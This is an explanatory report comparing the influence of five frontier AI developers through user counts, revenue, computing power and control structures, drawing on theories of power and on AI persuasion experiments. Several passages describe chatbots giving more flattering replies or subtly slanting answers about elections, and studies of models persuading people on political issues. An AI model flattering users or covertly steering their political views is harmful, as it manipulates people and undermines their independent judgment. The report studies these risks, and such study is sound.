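# Comparing the influence of frontier AI developers: users, revenue, computing power and public trust

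## The developers being compared and why their influence matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies can do this, because it takes scarce researchers and enormous numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). All are American companies or belong to one. More than a billion people use their products, and investors, regulators, journalists and voters often ask which of them has the most influence. The answer depends heavily on the measure, and the usual ones are users, revenue, computing power and public trust.

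### What a model is and how developers sell it

An AI model of the kind these companies build is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a photograph, a page of computer code) into an output. In training, computers run the program on vast amounts of text and other material, compare its outputs with the ones the developer wants, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating the process often for months. After training, the developer can run the model as often as its machines allow. Running a model, for example to produce a chatbot's reply, is called inference. Each reply uses some computing power, so the cost of running an AI product rises with its audience much more than it does for ordinary software.

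AI developers train and run their models on the same stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs for models that customers use.

One of the two main ways developers charge for inference is a chatbot subscription, a flat monthly fee for a better version of a product many others use free. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen was paying. The company has also begun to sell advertising.

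A business that wants to build a model into its own product usually pays by use. For example, an insurer's claims-reading software might send each claim to the developer's computers through an API (application programming interface, a standard connection between programs) and receive the model's output. The insurer pays by the amount of text, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. The bill has no built-in limit, and it can grow very large when the customer runs agents, programs in which a model works through a long task, such as writing and testing code, with little human help.

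In April 2026 Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers that each spent over 1 million dollars a year, according to Neowin's article *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. Together, these customers bring in at least as much revenue as four million individual subscribers paying 20 dollars a month.

Many customers reach the developers through cloud providers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing power. These companies supply developers with chips for training and inference, and resell the developers' models to businesses that already have an account with them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips, while Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1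 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### The companies

OpenAI was founded in 2015 but had no consumer product until it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It now sells subscriptions to individuals, offers programmers a coding agent called Codex, and has more than two million business customers by its own count, CTV News reported. OpenAI announced that business sales made up over 40% of its revenue and that it expected them to match consumer sales by the end of 2026. It is not part of a larger technology company, though it depends on several of them for chips. It has not yet sold shares on a stock exchange. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its offering in 2027.

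Anthropic is also a standalone company. Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president, led the group of former OpenAI researchers who founded it in 2021 with a focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It sells a family of models called Claude, partly through subscriptions but mainly by charging businesses according to how much they use. It is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' financial interests. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after it raised 81.3 billion dollars in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

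Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Google. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain research group in 2023. The laboratory develops the Gemini models, and Google sells them through a Gemini chatbot for the public, usage-based cloud access for businesses, and AI features in existing products, such as the generated summaries in Google Search. As a cloud provider, Google also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct rival of its laboratory, and resells Anthropic's models.

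Meta Superintelligence Labs is likewise part of a much larger business, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, so the return on its AI work is largely indirect. Large models help choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. Epoch AI describes these systems as probably very lucrative, although neither Meta nor Google discloses hard numbers for them. As of early 2026, Meta had no cloud division and rented some computing power from Google and CoreWeave in addition to using its own chips.

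SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI division of SpaceX, the spaceflight company that Elon Musk controls. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. Quartz lists its flagship products as Grok, a chatbot, and X, the social network once called Twitter. Its customers are mostly individual subscribers and, on X, advertisers. The merger put both products under the same owner as a rocket business and the satellite internet service Starlink, as Scientific American pointed out in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*. SpaceX has also started renting out some of its data-centre capacity to companies including Anthropic and Google.

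China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer for each use. The six leading Chinese firms together earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but revenue is a poor guide to how many people use open-weight models.

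### Three measures with three leaders

In late 2026, a different one of these companies led on each of three measures.

OpenAI had the largest audience, claiming a collective 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Anthropic had the highest revenue among companies that specialise in AI models. It reported run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, of $81 billion, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Google owned the most AI chips, with roughly a quarter of the world's total computing capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

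These figures are consistent with one another. Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing, while Anthropic's customers include many firms that spend very large sums. Anthropic can earn that revenue while owning almost none of the chips it uses because it rents them, partly from Google. Google divides its own chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside customers, so DeepMind has considerably fewer to work with than Google owns.

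The comparison is rough in other ways. The chip estimate is most of a year older than the other two figures. Google and Meta each earn far more in total than Anthropic, mainly from advertising, and are left out of the revenue comparison only because it covers AI specialists. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic records the customer's whole payment for sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only its own share, which raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. Even with perfect figures, there would be no reason to expect one company to top every list.

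### Why people ask who leads

Some of the interest in these developers' influence is commercial, since investors want to know which companies will succeed. The more serious interest comes from several separate worries about what a leading developer could do, and a person may hold one and dismiss the rest.

One concern is market dominance. When a few sellers control a product that other businesses need, they can raise prices, decide who gets access and keep newcomers out. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic together make up most of the frontier AI market, and in late 2025 every other company dedicated to model development had run-rate revenue below 1 billion dollars. Computing power is concentrated in a different group of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according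 to Epoch AI. A software firm may therefore worry about Anthropic's prices while Anthropic worries about Amazon and Google, which supply it, resell its models and compete with it for users. Anthropic passed OpenAI in reported run-rate revenue only during 2026, and such a recent change of leader gives little reason to think that any single developer has locked up the market, though the two together may still dominate it.

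Another worry is that developers could sway public opinion. A developer chooses what goes into training, which outputs training rewards and what standing instructions its chatbot runs under. Unlike newspaper articles, chatbot replies are private and differ from person to person, so outsiders could find it hard to notice a slight slant across hundreds of millions of conversations. Several of these companies also control older channels of information. Google ranks search results and now places generated summaries among them, Meta selects what appears in its users' feeds, and SpaceX owns both a chatbot and a social network. Wide reach makes this kind of influence possible, but it does not show that people believe what they read there or that any developer is trying to change their minds.

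People also worry about developers' influence over governments. Firms in every industry lobby, but frontier developers have some less common advantages. Officials who write rules for AI often depend on the developers to learn what the newest models can do. A ministry or army that builds its work around one company's models, or its rockets, may hesitate to confront that company. Financial size could have a similar effect. Anthropic has reported 900.9 billion dollars in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity, and a government might hesitate to take any step that could bring down a firm that has committed so much to so many suppliers. That is conjecture about how officials would behave, and there is evidence of pressure in the other direction. Nolan found that the risks Anthropic described to investors include an ongoing legal fight with the US Department of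 War, formerly the Department of Defense.

The most serious worry is that one developer, or the few people who run it, might gain power that nobody can check. Courts, regulators, shareholders and competitors normally constrain a company's leaders, who also need their employees' cooperation. Advanced AI could weaken several of these restraints at once. If models come to do most AI research, a developer with a slight lead might quickly extend it, and it would need fewer people who could refuse to cooperate. Developers are working to automate AI research in this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and noted the company's argument that it would lose to its rivals without it.

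Who controls the developer therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic set out its arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before offering shares to the public. A single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters but no right to profits. It belongs to a company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic presents the trust as a way to keep the company to its public purpose, and the two arrangements together protect management from investors who might want faster profits at the expense of safety. They also leave fewer outsiders able to overrule the founders. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, with the employees'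 votes, they can override the trust. Anthropic is not necessarily the most tightly held of the five developers, because Musk controls SpaceX, and Anthropic's arrangements are public only because it has just sold shares, which OpenAI has not yet done in a public offering.

These worries may call for different measures. The number of people who use a chatbot matters for its influence on public opinion, but it is weak evidence of market dominance if most users pay nothing and could switch to a rival in minutes. Amazon and Microsoft matter a great deal to the supply of computing power, although Epoch AI does not rank either company's AI laboratory with Google's or Meta's. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers would gain no users or sales from it, but outsiders would have more reason to fear its unchecked power.

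## What influence means and what an indicator must show

A developer's influence is the difference its choices make to what other people, firms or governments do or believe. Estimating it requires comparing what happened after the developer made a choice with what would have happened if it had chosen otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people rely on indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as users or revenue, that they treat as signs of influence.

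This is a broad definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that many political theorists regard power as an "essentially contested" concept, one whose proper use people will never stop disputing, though some reject that description. The website Who Rules America? gives a narrower definition from the sociologist Max Weber, who saw power as the chance people have to realise their own will even when others resist. Influence in the broad sense doesn't require anyone to intend the result or resist it. If a developer changes how it trains a chatbot and the replies become more flattering, users may grow surer of their opinions. The company's choice would have made that difference even if nobody there wanted it and no user objected.

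Size, fame, capability and market power often accompany influence but are distinct from it. Size is how much a company has of something, such as staff, sales or machines. Fame is how many people know its name, though many of them may pay no attention to what it does. Capability is how well its models perform, but an excellent model that has not left the laboratory may not yet have changed anything outside it. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most customers. It is one form of influence, but a developer can have others without it. For example, an open-weight model may change what programmers build even if its developer has no control over prices.

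### Measuring a difference

*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, is a classic source for the idea of power as a difference. Dahl proposed that one actor has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do so, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who makes the same drivers turn off a road they meant to follow does have power over them.

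Dahl turned this into arithmetic. Let p₁ be the probability that a person does a certain thing if the actor intervenes, and p₂ the probability that the person does it if the actor stays out. The amount of power, M, is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M is zero when intervening changes nothing and negative when it backfires, as when a son reliably goes swimming if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

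The subtraction matters a lot for companies. Suppose governments adopt 70% of the rules that a developer lobbies for, and would have adopted 65% of them without its lobbying. M is then only 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05.

Dahl met this problem in a study of the US Senate. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by comparing how often the Senate passed measures each one supported with how often it passed measures he opposed. They had no systematic record of what the senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves as evidence. But a senator who merely guessed what the majority would do, and voted with it, would rank at the top without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, a developer that adopts a safety rule shortly before a government makes it compulsory may have shaped the law, or may only have read the draft and adopted the rule early.

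Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). One of his measures counted who successfully proposed or vetoed policies on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed on different issues, which suggested that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up, which leaves no decision to count. The political scientist David Baldwin replies in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that they attacked only one of the book's six measures of influence and left Dahl's underlying concept untouched.

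Baldwin seems right about the concept, because someone who keeps a proposal off the agenda has got other people to act differently, which is all that Dahl's definition requires. But the objection remains serious for anyone who relies on counting. A researcher who counts the bills that a developer supported will miss a bill that no legislator drafted because they expected the developer to oppose it.

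### Resources and hidden influence

Most figures people quote about developers describe resources. Dahl called all the resources an actor could use to affect others the base of its power, and considered the base inert until somebody uses it. A president's base includes the veto and the right to hand out government jobs. The president still has to use them to make a threat or a promise, and members of Congress have to respond.

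In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes two opposite mistakes about power. The first is to equate it with the resources behind it. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in post-war Iraq, but this did not give it power over events in either country. Google's chips are also a resource, and how much influence they give Google depends on what it does with them. The second mistake is to equate power with its visible use. Lukes argues that power is a capacity, which an actor may have without ever needing to use it.

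His main example of unused power comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while US Steel had built Gary and dominated it. US Steel rarely intervened. Its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and for years the company's reputation alone discouraged local politicians from raising the issue. Crenson also interviewed leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended to get less political attention where industry had a reputation for power.

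A count of US Steel's lobbying would have put its influence near zero, because the company had influence without having to ask for it. If Anthropic's spending commitments made officials hesitate without the company asking them to, that would be the same kind of influence.

Lukes describes three dimensions of power: open contests over decisions, control of the agenda, and the ability to shape what people want or believe so that they never form a complaint. A slanted chatbot could work in the third way, since users who gradually absorbed its slant would feel no pressure and report none.

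Such influence is very hard to prove because people who seem content have not shown a different preference by opposing the policy. A researcher has to find other evidence of what they would have wanted, and Lukes admits that this evidence will never be conclusive. He suggests looking at similar places where the suspected influence is weaker, as Crenson did, or at periods when it lapses. Baldwin is not persuaded even by the case of Gary, where Lukes assumes that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If residents feared that it would, they may have kept quiet because they decided that the jobs mattered more.

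Baldwin also objects to Lukes building people's interests into the meaning of power. In the book's first edition, in 1974, Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. By 2005 he had conceded that this was a mistake, because the powerful can also serve other people's interests, as a good teacher does. Defining influence as a difference avoids this problem. A developer whose chatbot persuades thousands of people to see a doctor has influenced them, and whether it did them good is a separate question.

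### Dependence and alternatives

Much of a developer's hold over its customers comes from what they would lose without it. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this idea. He thought it meaningless to say that someone "has power" without adding over whom, because power belongs to a relation between two parties, and the same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. His central proposal was an equation:

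power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A when B wants what A can provide more strongly, and less when B has better alternatives. An alternative reduces that dependence less if it is harder or more expensive to use. In one of Emerson's examples, a house builder needs a loan and only one agency in town lends money, so the builder has to take its terms. When a second agency opens, the first loses power over the builder even though its own business hasn't changed.

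Dependence usually runs in both directions, as it does between Anthropic and Google. Emerson thought the strength of mutual dependence matters even when it is equal. Two firms that could each ruin the other are in a very different position from two that could each leave with little loss. He also expected unequal relations to change. The weaker party may learn to want less, look for other suppliers, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or join forces with others in the same position, as hospitals would if they negotiated jointly with a developer.

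Emerson assumed the equality in his equation and left later research to find out how wanting and alternatives combine, so the equation alone can't be used to calculate a number.

Dependence is a good guide to influence in bargaining, where one side makes demands of the other, but a poor guide to influence over beliefs. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, but a persuasive chatbot may meet no resistance. Someone who opens a chatbot out of curiosity and could close it at any moment hardly depends on its developer, yet may come away with a new opinion about a vaccine.

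### From leading on a measure to having the most influence

Claims about which developer matters most usually rest on an argument like this:

1. Developer X leads on indicator Y.
2. Indicator Y tracks influence.
3. Therefore, developer X has the most influence.

The first premise needs accurate and comparable figures, which can be hard to get. The second is more troublesome because "tracks" is ambiguous. The conclusion requires Y to put the leading developers in the same order as their influence does, but "tracks" may mean only that companies with more of Y tend to have more influence. This weaker claim is plausible for users, revenue and chips, since a firm with a billion users probably matters more than one with a thousand. However, an indicator can separate large developers from start-ups and still rank the large ones wrongly.

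A developer's user count does not measure its power over each user. Suppose one developer has a billion casual users, each of whom could switch to a rival in a minute. Another has a thousand customers, all of them hospitals that have rebuilt their record-keeping and emergency admissions around its model. If both developers announce that they will keep and study every conversation, casual users who mind will leave. A hospital that minds might need a year to test a replacement and retrain its staff, so it will probably accept the new terms for at least that year. The second developer therefore has much more power over each of its customers, as Emerson's theory would predict.

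The ranking can reverse if the developers act differently. Suppose the first developer slants its chatbot's replies about an election, and one user in a thousand changes sides. That is a million people, far more than the second developer could reach through a thousand hospitals. Being able to quit a chatbot in a minute protects users only from things they notice and dislike.

Lukes asks how to compare affecting many people slightly with affecting a few deeply, and concludes that the concept of power provides no rule for deciding. Dahl had earlier reached much the same view by comparing his own influence with that of the New Haven police. He could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no valid way to combine the number of people, the range of behaviour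 and the change in probability into a single scale. Anyone who merges several indicators into one ranking of developers has to invent such a scale.

The second premise can also fail for a company that leads on every measure. Suppose the market leader launches an agent in March that can do most of a junior accountant's work, and firms everywhere reorganise. Two rivals have nearly identical products ready for June. The leader set off the change, but if it had held back, the change would have come about three months later, and accounting would have looked much the same by the end of the year.

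Lukes discusses a related case in which two actors each do enough to change what a third party does. Neither made the difference, because the other would have sufficed, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody had power over the third party. Lukes therefore distinguishes the "operative" exercise of power, which is doing enough to produce a result, from the "effective" exercise of power, which is making the difference. Influence, understood as a difference, is the effective kind, so each developer's influence can be close to zero even when the developers together have transformed an industry. In that case it makes more sense to ask about the influence of the whole group.

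Rivals can also cancel out some of a developer's choices more easily than others, so a developer may have considerable power to start something even when it has almost no power to stop it. If five developers offer a service and one withdraws it, little changes, because customers go to the other four. But if all five have refused to offer it, any one of them can change a great deal by offering it.

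### Four questions to ask of an indicator

Inferring influence from a figure starts with asking whom the influence is over. A count of weekly users is evidence about individuals, and revenue from business customers is evidence mainly about firms. Neither is direct evidence of influence over ministers or judges. It also matters what the influence is about. For example, a developer might be able to make a hospital pay more without having any say in how its surgeons operate.

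A developer makes less difference if its customers could get the same thing elsewhere, or if rivals were about to make the same choice. Few of the usual figures contain any information about either possibility. A researcher has to look for it separately, for example by finding out how soon competitors release similar products, or how long customers take to switch, which bears on how much they depend on a supplier in practice.

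Indicators of influence differ in how much they depend on the future. The number of people who used a chatbot last week describes past use. A company's chips partly indicate what it will be able to do next year, and its share price reflects investors' guesses about profits much further ahead. Run-rate revenue is also partly a forecast, although it looks like a current figure. Emerson's theory gives a reason to distrust such projections, because customers who feel too dependent on a company start looking for ways to reduce that dependence.

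Who produced the figure also matters. OpenAI counted its own weekly users and could choose what to count as a user. Epoch AI estimated Google's share of computing capacity from outside, so it had less reason to flatter the company but had to rely on more guesswork. A figure with known faults may still be the best one available. Dahl defended using defective measures, arguing that a clear concept at least helps researchers see what is wrong with them. In the Senate study, researchers could not tell from the votes what each senator had done beforehand. Similarly, a user count doesn't include what those people would have done without the product.

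## User numbers and influence over what people read and believe

A chatbot's user count is the most familiar evidence of its developer's influence over the public, and it shows roughly how many people the developer can reach. How much the developer could change those people's beliefs depends on what they ask about, how often they use the chatbot and how persuasive its replies are.

### What counts as a user

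Daily active users are the people or accounts that use a product at least once on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users are counted the same way over a week or a month. Someone who opens ChatGPT every Sunday and on no other day is counted in every weekly figure but in only one daily figure out of seven. Someone who tries it only once in September adds as much to that month's count as someone who works with it all day. A product's monthly figure can't be smaller than its figure for any week in that month, and it is much larger when many people use the product rarely.

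The term "user" is also imprecise. Companies can see accounts and devices but have to estimate how many people are behind them. A person with separate work and home accounts counts as two users, while a family that shares a login counts as one. *sensortowerR 2.0*, the guide to a program that downloads data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, warns that some of the firm's audience totals are sums of platform or device users and "not deduplicated people".

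Other measures count sessions or minutes of activity. A session is one stretch of use, for example opening an app, asking about a rash and closing it. Minutes are a rough measure of attention. Epoch AI points out that both miss some of the growth in use, because a newer model may produce much longer responses in the same number of sessions.

### Company counts and outside estimates

By October 2026 OpenAI and Google each claimed more than a billion users, but OpenAI counted them weekly and Google monthly. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) traces both figures. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in late February, passed 1 billion in August and later claimed 1.2 billion. Google's Gemini app had about 650 million monthly users in 2025 and passed 1 billion in August 2026. Some of Gemini's monthly users must not use it every week, so ChatGPT's lead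 is larger than the difference between the two totals. However, OpenAI's latest figure may not be for ChatGPT alone, because the company described it as a "collective" total and its finance chief spoke of people who "come to us".

Analytics firms estimate audiences from outside. Sensor Tower observes the activity of a sample of users, called a panel, and scales it up to the whole population, which lets it apply one method to every company. For May 2026 it estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The ChatGPT estimate is consistent with OpenAI's own count, which was between 900 million and 1 billion weekly users at the time. The Gemini estimate is about a quarter below the 900 million that Google announced that month. Either the panel missed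 those users or Google counted kinds of use that Sensor Tower left out, and outsiders can't tell which.

Anthropic doesn't publish a total number of users for Claude, so only outside estimates are available. Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimated that Claude's mobile app had 157 million monthly users in August 2026, up from 9 million a year earlier. Sensor Tower's estimate of 245 million for May also includes website users. Both firms found that Claude grew very fast, but neither estimate is precise enough to rank products with similar numbers of users.

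### AI inside search and social media

Some assistants reach people who didn't seek them out, because they are built into apps those people already use. Meta said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, 20 months after launch. It grew that quickly because Meta had put it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and its other apps. Meta has not given a total since. SpaceX reported 117 million monthly users for Grok in March 2026, but The News in Data notes that SpaceX didn't explain in its filing how it counts people who use Grok inside X.

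Counting only standalone apps creates the opposite problem by missing use elsewhere. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on app data, put Meta AI ahead of Gemini among daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, by 17.7% to 17.2%. Its writer, Adam Blacker, cautioned that the figures cover only mobile apps and that people can reach Gemini in several other ways.

Google Search is the largest omission from counts of chatbot users. Google places AI Overviews, its generated summaries, on nearly four in ten US searches, according to Similarweb data in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Someone who reads one of these summaries about a vaccine has read a Google model's answer without opening Gemini, so the counts don't include them. The same article reports that 95% of ChatGPT users also use Google, so Google can show generated text to almost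 all of ChatGPT's users, although a short summary gives it less room to argue than a conversation would.

### Why ChatGPT has 46% of one market and 81% of another

In June 2026 several outlets reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the assistant market. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Five months later, EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported an estimate by Graphite, a marketing agency that works from Similarweb's data, that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions in September and that no rival reached 10%. The two firms measured different things, so the higher figure does not mean that ChatGPT nearly doubled its share over the summer.

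Sensor Tower's shares appear to be shares of a sum. Dividing each service's users by its share gives the total the firm must have used:

ChatGPT: 1,100 million ÷ 0.464 ≈ 2,370 million

Gemini: 662 million ÷ 0.277 ≈ 2,390 million

Claude: 245 million ÷ 0.103 ≈ 2,380 million

All three come to about 2.4 billion, as one would expect if Sensor Tower added up the users of every assistant. Its "True Audience" measure deduplicates users "across web and app", so a person who uses both ChatGPT's website and its app counts once. But it doesn't deduplicate across rival services, so a person who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would count three times in the total.

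A product's share can therefore fall even if it loses no users. Suppose a hundred people use only ChatGPT, giving it a 100% share. If forty of them also install Gemini, the sum of users rises to 140 and ChatGPT's share falls to 71%, although all hundred people still use it. Something like this may have happened in 2026. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Sensor Tower's summary of its own report, dates the fall in ChatGPT's share below half to March, two months before ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users.

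Reach, the proportion of all chatbot users who use a given service, is a more useful measure of influence over the public. The 2.4 billion total counts some people more than once, so the number of different people is smaller and ChatGPT's reach must be at least 46.4%. Its reach would be 100%, with the same published shares, if every user of a rival assistant also used ChatGPT. Nobody has published the overlap between services needed to calculate the actual figure. Apptopia saw Grok's users increasingly trying other chatbots during the summer, and Graphite believes that many people use several.

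Graphite avoids the overlap by counting sessions. It explained its method in an earlier edition of its study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. A website visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity or at midnight, and an app session lasts while the person is using the app. Graphite adds the two together for each chatbot. For September 2026, it estimated 61.35 billion sessions for ChatGPT out of about 76 billion for six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek.

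Session counts reflect how often each user returns as well as the number of users, and frequency of use seems to explain most of the difference between 46% and 81%. ChatGPT's 61 billion sessions, divided by Sensor Tower's figure of 1.1 billion users, come to about 56 per user in the month, or nearly two a day. Gemini had less than a tenth of all sessions, or fewer than 7.6 billion, which comes to under 12 for each of its 662 million users. The comparison combines two firms' panels and two different months, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

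Measuring time spent gives a result in between. Huang gives monthly averages of about 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the May audiences would put ChatGPT at about 71% of the time people spend with the three, Gemini at 20% and Claude at 9%. ChatGPT's users open it about five times as often as Gemini's users open Gemini, but they spend only about twice as long with it, which means many of their sessions must be short.

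Graphite's figures also have weaknesses. It defines a session differently for apps and websites, so a commuter who opens a chatbot five times in twenty minutes may produce five sessions in the app but only one visit on the website. This favours chatbots that people use mostly on phones. Graphite checked Similarweb's website data against the actual traffic of eight sites and found a close match in most cases, but it could not check the app data, which accounted for 83% of all sessions worldwide. The company also sells services to make clients visible in search engines and chatbots, and its chief executive, who wrote the study, acknowledges a financial interest in AI looking large.

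The estimates have also changed between editions. The first edition put all chatbot use at 45 billion sessions a month in late 2025, while the latest implies about 55 billion for September 2025. Adding DeepSeek probably explains only part of the difference. Graphite has dropped the comparison that made the first edition famous, which put AI use at 56% of the size of search. It no longer considers such a comparison reliable, according to Southern (2026) in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

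Other measures give different shares. ChatGPT received 56.6% of website visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which also relies on Similarweb. ChatGPT also accounted for 95% of the visitors that AI assistants sent to other websites in August, according to Loupia's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (2026). Firms can also report different figures under the same label. Fortune (2026) reported Apptopia's estimate that ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen to 45.3% in January, when Sensor Tower still put it above half.

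| What the share divides | Period (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, added up across services | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Website visits, seven chatbots | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Website and app sessions, six chatbots | September | about 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Visits passed on to other websites | August | 95% | under 3% | – | Loupia |

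ChatGPT leads in every row, so it is fairly certain to be the largest service. The size of its lead is less certain, and any concentration score based on these shares depends on which row is used. The last row is the most direct evidence about what people read, but it covers only visits from AI assistants, which are a small part of site traffic. Huang estimates that they make up just over 1.5% of traffic even at Walmart and Target, which have both integrated with assistants.

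### What people ask chatbots about

A developer with many users has little influence over their opinions if they use its chatbot only for tasks such as tidying up spreadsheets. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) sorted about a million messages that ordinary account holders sent between May 2024 and June 2025. It classed 51.6% as asking, where the person wanted information or advice, and 34.6% as doing, such as requests to rewrite an email or produce code. The remaining 13.8% were expressing, where the person wanted neither information nor a task done. Graphite, which uses these categories in its own estimates, gives choosing a health plan as an example of asking. A reply that slightly favoured one plan could matter a good deal to an insurer.

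People also come to rely on chatbots for more things over time. OpenAI studied a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of tasks.

Politics makes up a small share of Americans' conversations with Claude. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of these conversations in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. In about one in ten thousand, the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

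Those are small shares of a very large total. Graphite's first edition estimated 5.4 billion chatbot sessions a month in the United States. If 0.51% of them concerned elections, that would be about 28 million a month, with around half a million requests for voting advice. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because they assume that users of other chatbots behave like Claude's and that a session is about the same as a conversation.

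### Persuasion in experiments

Experiments can compare what people believe after talking to an AI model with what they would have believed otherwise, which user counts cannot do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings, which closely resembles Dahl's measure of power.

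The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

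The study also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Its results bear on which developers have an advantage:

- Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stage, differed by 3.5 points.
- An instruction to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
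- Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

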